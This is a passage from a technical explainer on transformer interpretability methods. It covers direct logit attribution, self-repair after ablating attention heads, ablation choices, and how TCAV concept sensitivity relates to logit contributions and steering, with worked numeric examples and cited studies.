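new logit = u · (r + Δ) / S′ = (S/S′) × (u · r / S + u · Δ / S)

The first term in the brackets is the old logit. The second is the change in the head's direct effect, measured with the old scale. Subtracting the old logit from both sides gives

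change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × old logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose S/S′ is 1.02, the old logit is 15 and the direct effect changes by −0.5. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The logit therefore falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, because the 2% change in scale offsets the other 0.29.

The scale usually falls because a head's output tends to point partly in the same direction as the rest of the stream. Removing that output shortens the stream, so the model divides everything else by a smaller number. This explains why Rushing and Nanda found self-repair even for heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B, where no other head or MLP layer reads their output.

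The amount of repair depends on the measure. The same formula applies to a logit difference, with the old difference in place of the old logit. If the correct token leads its rival by 2, the first term is only 0.04 and the lead falls by 0.47, close to the 0.5 expected from DLA.

In the example, DLA gives 0.5, but the effect with the new scale is 0.21. The formula also explains why Baroni and colleagues found that DLA was off by about half of the true direct effect in GPT-2 small. The discrepancy fell to zero in a version they had fine-tuned to work with a constant scale, but was 58% in a control model with the same amount of fine-tuning and ordinary normalisation. They measured only the correct token's logit, so the discrepancy may be smaller for logit differences.

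It is less certain how much self-repair comes from normalisation. Rushing and Nanda suggest that it may be about 30%, but they calculated normalisation's share of the head's direct effect, not its share of the total repair. In the worked example, normalisation repairs 58% of the direct effect but accounts for all of the self-repair. Rushing and Nanda also set negative shares to 0% and shares above 100% to 100%. If two tokens have shares of −40% and +40%, this adjustment changes their average from 0% to 20%. They describe the figure as an indication that the effect exists, not a precise estimate.

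Normalisation is a minor cause in the best-known case. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three name movers from GPT-2 small and measured how much more the backup heads then mattered. When they kept the normalisation scales at their original values, about 80% of this increase remained.

### Choosing what to put in the component's place

Even two ways of ablating the same head can give different results. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) notes that zero ablation removes a head's average output, which mean ablation keeps. Zero ablation therefore tends to disturb the normalisation scale more. Rushing and Nanda tested one head in Pythia-160M on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. The scale fell on 100% of those tokens with zero ablation, 98.75% with mean ablation and 90.66% with resample ablation.

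If the scale falls far enough, removing a component that supports a token can raise that token's logit. If S/S′ were 1.05 in the earlier example, the logit would change by 0.75 − 0.525, a rise of about 0.2. Rushing and Nanda observed such rises when they zeroed a last-layer head that had been supporting the correct token. An analyst who looked only at the ablation would conclude that the head had opposed the token.

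Mean and resample ablation can also change the output by different amounts, because later components are not linear. Suppose a neuron outputs max(0, input − 1), and the head supplies an input of 0 on half the prompts and 2 on the other half. Mean ablation replaces the input with its average, 1, so the neuron outputs 0. Resample ablation replaces it with 0 or 2, equally often, so the neuron outputs 0 or 1, with an average of 0.5.

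Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three methods on one scale. They pair each prompt with one that has the opposite answer, such as a true statement and a false version of it. If m is the midpoint between a neuron's activations on the two prompts, then

dose = (new activation − m) / (original activation − m)

Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so their midpoint, m, is 2. On the true statement, a dose of 1 leaves the activation at 3. A dose of 0 sets it to 2, which removes the difference between true and false, and a dose of −1 sets it to 1, the activation from the false statement.

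| Replacement | New activation | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Mean of the two | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Value from a true statement | 3 | +1 | −1 |
| Value from a false statement | 1 | −1 | +1 |

In this case, zero ablation makes the true statement look more false than an actual false one and doubles the signal on the false statement, so it doesn't remove the neuron's signal. Mean ablation is neutral here, but an average over many statements will differ from the midpoint of most individual pairs.

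Zero ablation and mean ablation sometimes give similar results. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that knocking out the five attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B most important for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, reduced performance by about 41% with zero ablation and 36% with mean ablation.

The measured effect of removing an attention head can depend on where the code sets values to zero. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares two methods. The first zeroes the head's own values before the layer combines its heads, which isolates that head. The second zeroes the same positions in the layer's combined output, where every position already mixes all the heads, so it does not isolate one. On a copying task, the two methods' results had a correlation of only 0.057, and their lists of the five most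 important heads had none in common.

### Why later components compensate

The best-understood cause is copy suppression. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name movers. When earlier components predict a token that has already appeared in the text, this head attends back to that token and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier components may predict "love" again, and the head lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely. With everything except this behaviour removed, the head kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions for web text.

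Copy suppression leads to self-repair because a head that suppresses "Mary" has less to suppress once the name movers stop writing "Mary". When McDougall and colleagues ablated the name movers, the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total recovery in later heads' contributions. The backup heads also contributed, through a different mechanism.

Rushing and Nanda propose a broader explanation, iterative inference. On this view, each layer refines a provisional prediction in the residual stream. Several heads can make the same refinement, and the first to make it also produces a signal that stops the others from repeating it. If an ablation removes that head, the signal is missing and the next head makes the refinement instead.

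Some evidence fits this explanation. Backup heads sometimes copy names on ordinary text when nothing has been ablated, and they start doing so in the name task if they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. In GPT-2 Medium, adding one head's output to its own input reduced its contribution, and a larger addition reduced it more, but other heads contributed more. Rushing and Nanda also report, from informal observation, that the heads that continue repeated sequences don't seem to be repaired. The S-inhibition heads are another difficulty for the explanation, because they are part of a specialised sequence of steps that other layers don't easily duplicate.

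### Switching on or letting go

Ahmad and colleagues argue that the components that compensate for an ablated component were already opposing it, and that ablation only removes what they were opposing. The term "backup" instead suggests a component that switches on when another fails.

They tested this by having versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral with 7 to 9 billion parameters judge whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. They changed these neurons' activations in steps, from a dose of 1 down to −1 and beyond, and measured how much 81 later neurons and other directions contributed to the correct answer. If a component switched on only after a failure, its contribution would stay flat and then rise. If it always opposed the main neurons, its contribution would follow a straight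 line.

The contributions of 68 of the 81 components changed steadily with the dose, 52 of them in the opposite direction to those of the main neurons. Summed over true and false statements, one Gemma neuron lowered the correct answer's lead by 2.1 in the intact model and raised it by 1.1 at a dose of −1. Lines fitted to the contributions at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted those at 0.5 and −0.5 with a typical error of 9% of each component's range.

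This is good evidence against a sudden switch, at least in this task. Patrawala and colleagues likewise found that layers respond almost linearly when the previous layer's output grows or shrinks. But Ahmad and colleagues studied one task at one position, and they selected components whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth. They also tested so few doses that a different smooth curve could fit the results. They attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined to normalisation. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's estimate, because swapping a signal for its opposite need not shorten the residual stream as deleting it does.

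### Finding backups in other models

When Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers in the name task, the correct name's lead fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backup heads' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. They then removed the name movers again but held the backup heads at their original outputs, and the lead fell by a further 0.57. The backup heads' response therefore causes some of the repair. That further drop is only about half of the 1.11 increase in the backup heads' contribution, perhaps because other components compensated for them.

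Neither DLA nor single ablations on the intact model can reliably find backup heads, because a head that contributes nothing until another head fails looks the same as one that never matters. Gong and colleagues ablate each head twice, once in the intact model and once with the main heads already missing, and look for heads whose effect grows. This method identified GPT-2 small's backup heads well. In eight other models, it selected heads that explained the continuation of repeated sequences better than random heads did. The evidence across different mechanisms is weaker. In 12 test cases, the average correlation between a head's score and the repair it carried out was only 0.12.

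Some behaviours may have no compact backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) identified the connections that four models use to process whether something is alive, removed them and repeated the search. It found almost nothing that could replace them, though the search could have missed a backup spread thinly over many components.

### Two questions about one head

DLA measures what a head writes in the intact model, while ablation measures what the model does when the head's output is replaced with a particular substitute.

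To explain how the model produced its answer, a researcher needs the DLA result, even if another head could have made the same contribution. The ablation result is the one needed for deciding whether to delete the head, because the remaining components will change their outputs in the edited model, as they did in the ablation.

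## How concept sensitivity and logit contribution are related

An analyst who applies both methods to the same activation can get results with opposite signs, and both can be correct. Concept sensitivity is the rate at which the logit changes as the activation moves in the concept's direction, including changes that come through later components. Direct logit attribution (DLA) measures the amount the activation adds directly to the logit, without those later effects.

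### One equation for both methods

Let a be the residual stream at the last position after a middle layer of a transformer. Later components read a and add R(a), so the final stream is a + R(a). Let u be the direction for a logit difference, with the gain and the normalisation scale included, and hold the scale fixed. Leaving out constants,

logit difference = u · a + u · R(a)

This is Wendler's split, applied to the whole stream instead of one head's output. If v is a CAV of length one, the concept sensitivity is the rate at which the logit difference changes as a moves along v:

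sensitivity = u · v + u · (Jv)

J is the derivative of R at a, the matrix of rates at which the later components' total output changes with each number in a. The first term is the direct contribution that DLA would calculate for one unit of v, and the second is the indirect effect through the later components.

Suppose u = (1, −1) and v = (1, 0), so u · v = 1. For each unit of v, a later head writes an extra (−0.4, 0.8), which changes the logit difference by −0.4 − 0.8 = −1.2. The sensitivity is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. The concept appears to support the answer under DLA, but adding a little of it to this activation would slightly lower the answer's lead.

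The indirect part depends on a, so it can change from prompt to prompt. If v has no effect on the later head's output on another prompt, the sensitivity there is +1. If the prompts are split evenly between these two kinds, the TCAV score is 0.5, although the direct term is 1 on every prompt.

Gradient software normally lets the normalisation scale vary too, which adds a third term equal to minus the logit difference times the scale's relative growth rate. If the logit difference is 5 and the scale grows by 2% per unit of v, this term is −0.1 and the sensitivity becomes −0.3.

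### Rates and amounts

Sensitivity measures the effect of adding one more unit of the concept, while a logit contribution measures the effect of an output that is already present. The table continues the fixed-scale example with a component that writes different amounts of v.

| Amount written along v | Direct contribution | Estimated total effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 3 × (−0.2) = −0.6 |
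| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | −2 × 1 = −2 | −2 × (−0.2) = +0.4 |

In the last row, the component contributes negatively even though the direct rate is positive, because it writes the opposite of the concept. The direct contributions are exact if the scale is held fixed. The total effects are estimates, because the rate may not stay constant, for instance when the concept is saturated.

The two methods give the same result if the analyst multiplies the sensitivity by the amount a component writes and no later component changes the logit difference in response. They may still measure that amount from different baselines. DLA compares a component's output with zero, but if activations without the concept average 2 units along a CAV, an activation with 3 units has only 1 more than usual.

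### Separating direct from indirect gradients

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) needed to separate the two terms when they traced how parts of a four-layer language model influence one another. They split the model's weight matrices into subcomponents, each of which reads one direction in its input. A subcomponent's activation is the strength of that reading.

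An ordinary derivative of one activation with respect to an earlier one covers every route between them. To keep only the direct route, the researchers treat all the other subcomponents as constants while differentiating, which programmers call stopping the gradient. They then calculate

attribution = direct derivative × source's activation × source's causal importance

Multiplying the rate by the activation gives an amount. Causal importance ranges from 0 to 1 and estimates whether the model needs the source on this input, so the formula ignores subcomponents the model doesn't need.

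In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". The largest direct attribution to "her" comes from an attention subcomponent in the last layer, and removing that subcomponent makes "his" the top prediction. Tracing the attributions backwards leads to a first-layer MLP subcomponent at "princess" that is active on female names, among other things. DLA alone would not have traced the prediction back past the last layer, but a chain of direct attributions can recover part of the indirect effect, one step at a time.

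A short chain of subcomponents can produce the answer alone without accounting for how the full model keeps competing predictions down. Six subcomponents gave "her" a probability of 0.895, but this fell below 0.0005 when the researchers partly restored the others in a combination chosen to do the most damage. Under the same kind of test, a set of 150 subcomponents kept the probability at 0.443.

The same technique works with a CAV. In the earlier example, an ordinary gradient gives −0.2, and treating all later components as constants gives 1. The difference, −1.2, is the indirect part. Stopping the gradient at one later head at a time would show which head produces it.

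### When the output is linear in the chosen layer

When only linear steps follow a layer, a single CAV's score in that layer can only be 0 or 1. *E-TCAV* (Aslam, Chattha and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a logit of the form w · h + b. The sensitivity is w · v for every input, so the score is 1 if w · v is positive and 0 otherwise.

A score of 1 in such a layer doesn't measure strength, because w · v could be 0.001. A mean score of 0.7 over many CAVs there means that 70% of the fitted CAVs had a positive sensitivity, not that the concept supports the class for 70% of its inputs. The amount of the concept still varies between inputs, so its contribution to the logit, (w · v)(v · h), varies too.

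The average-pooling layer of ResNet, Inception and DenseNet classifiers meets this condition because only a linear step follows it. In a transformer language model, the residual stream after the last layer also meets it if the final normalisation's scale is held fixed. In both cases R is zero, so the sensitivity equals the direct term. The scale varies between prompts, but it is always positive, so it can't change the sign of the sensitivity.

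Reward models score a whole reply instead of predicting a token, but they also end in a linear step. *reward-lens* (2026) explains that the score therefore splits exactly into contributions from the model's components.

Aslam and colleagues propose using the last linear layer as a faster substitute for the layers just before it. TCAV requires no gradients there, which cut the running time by 13% to 32% in their tests. They measure agreement between two layers as 1 minus the difference between their TCAV scores, averaged over concepts. Agreement was mostly above 0.75 for the four layers before the linear one, but it varied widely. The table shows one of the weaker cases, the concept "stripes" for four animal classes in ResNet50.

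| Blocks before the pooling layer | Agreement, difference of means | Agreement, SVM |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

If the pooling layer's score is exactly 0 or 1, agreement is the share of inputs whose sensitivity has the same sign in both layers. An agreement of 0.24 then means the signs were opposite for most inputs, so by the earlier chain-rule argument the two layers' CAVs represent different things. When used to classify faces, the same network had perfect agreement in all five blocks, so the substitute is misleading in some cases but not all.

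### Reading a concept direction as words

The direct term is easy to calculate for every token in the vocabulary. Ranking tokens by u(y) · v, where u(y) is the unembedding vector of token y and v is the concept direction, shows which tokens the direction promotes most and least. The ranking can reveal that a CAV is badly named. If the top tokens for a "politeness" direction are all greetings, the example sets may have differed in their use of greetings.

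For a given direction, the Jacobian lens gives a list of tokens that takes indirect effects into account, averaged over many prompts. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) uses the lens to rank tokens for a direction, and also rebuilds the direction from a small number of the lens's token vectors. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* notes that the basic lens covers only concepts that correspond to single tokens.

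### Finding the components that write a concept

DLA projects a component's output onto a token's direction. Projecting that output onto a CAV instead, as v · c, measures how much of the concept the component writes. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used this in *SWEET* to find out why irrelevant details in mathematics problems mislead language models.

They collected up to 20 problems per model that the model solved correctly until they added an irrelevant condition. From the differences in activations, they calculated two directions. One reflected the points in the reasoning that the condition affected most, and the other the average change over the whole response. They ranked neurons by how much they wrote along the first direction and heads by how much they wrote along the second. They then edited the output weights of the chosen components so that these could no longer write along the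 direction:

W′ = (I − vvᵀ)W

Here I is the identity matrix, so the edit removes the part of each output along v and keeps the rest. Across five models and five benchmarks, accuracy rose by an average of 11.8 percentage points on the altered problems and 2 points on the originals. This is good evidence that the directions matter, but weaker evidence for the ranking of heads, because the researchers edited every head with a positive average score. Editing an equal number of randomly chosen heads would test the ranking more directly.

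A component can write a concept without affecting the next token. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) replaced a model's MLP layers with sparse features, which are easier to interpret. For each prompt, they traced both the score of a concept probe and the logit of the next token, then removed the features that appeared in only one of the two traces. The table gives their results for Gemma-2-2B.

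| Features removed | Toxicity score | Next token changed | Truthfulness score | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Only in the concept trace | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
| Only in the token trace | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| In both traces | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

For toxicity, the features that produce the concept score are largely separate from those that determine the next word. A model can represent a quotation as abusive and still continue the sentence neutrally. Some of this separation comes from the design, because the researchers chose features that mattered for one target and not the other. For truthfulness, the shared features had by far the largest effect on the concept score, so the overlap is greater.

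### Patching along the direction

Patching can test whether the model uses what its components write along v. The analyst uses the earlier formula for removing a concept to replace the amount of the concept in one prompt's activation with the amount in another's, and changes nothing else in the activation.

*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) swapped activation components along a single sentiment direction in one layer between positive and negative film reviews. This reversed the model's prediction 53.5% of the time. The researchers had found the direction by optimising the effect of such swaps, so an ordinary CAV might reverse fewer predictions.

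Running the patch twice, once with later components held at their original outputs and once with them recomputed, separates the two terms of the equation. In the example with u · v = 1, suppose the swap raises the amount of the concept by 3. The logit difference rises by 3 in the first run. In the second, it falls by about 0.6 if the sensitivity stays near −0.2.

### What makes a direction usable for control

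Even the full sensitivity of one logit doesn't determine whether the model will express a concept more often, because probabilities depend on all the logits. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, compare a concept direction with the set of tokens that express the concept. For a small step along the direction, the total probability of those tokens changes at the rate

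capacity × responsiveness × alignment

- Capacity is the standard deviation of the sensitivities of all the tokens' logits, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. It is high if the step changes some likely tokens' logits much more than others'.
- Responsiveness is √(P(1 − P)), where P is the total probability of the concept's tokens. It is close to zero if they are almost impossible or almost certain.
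- Alignment is the correlation, with the same weights, between a token's sensitivity and whether it expresses the concept.

Suppose "green" is the only token that expresses the concept, and all other tokens have the same sensitivity as each other.

| Probability of "green" | Sensitivity of "green" | Sensitivity of other tokens | Capacity | Responsiveness | Alignment | Change in probability per unit |
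|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 | +0.02 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

The sensitivity of the "green" logit is 2 in every row, so a TCAV analysis of that logit would give the same result for each row. In the last row, "green" becomes less likely because the other logits rise faster. Using a logit difference would have shown this, since its sensitivity is 2 − 4 = −2.

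Shafran and Geva tested 50 concepts in four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They added difference-of-means directions to activations in 16,000 passages of web text, then compared cases in the top and bottom quarter for each factor. Low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%, while low alignment could reverse it. The formula guarantees such a pattern for very small steps. The experiment showed that the pattern also holds for larger interventions, and that real cases differ enough for each factor to matter.

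The choice of tokens is less reliable. The set included every token that appeared in sentences written to express the concept but not in any of a few hundred neutral sentences. Ordinary words could therefore be included just because the neutral sentences happened not to contain them.

The prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is" shows why position matters. The researchers measured how adding a "green" direction at each position would affect the next word. Capacity was highest at the last position, more than three times that of earlier positions, but alignment there was only 0.14. At the word "green", seven positions earlier, alignment was 0.88, and the effect on the probability of answering "green" was 3.2 times as large as at the last position. DLA would have assigned no contribution to the earlier position because its effect is entirely indirect.

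The direction that would most promote a concept also varied with the context. Shafran and Geva calculated this direction for each passage, and in most of the models, the directions for the same concept in different passages had cosine similarities below 0.2. One fixed CAV can therefore promote a concept well on some prompts and poorly on others, even if it detects the concept reliably on all of them.

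They used these findings to fit "causal probes", linear classifiers restricted to the 128 directions to which the output responds most on average. Median detection accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%, but steering (adding the direction while the model writes) improved by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, on a score that combines expression of the concept with fluency. Causal probes often did only about as well as the difference of means, which is much simpler to compute.
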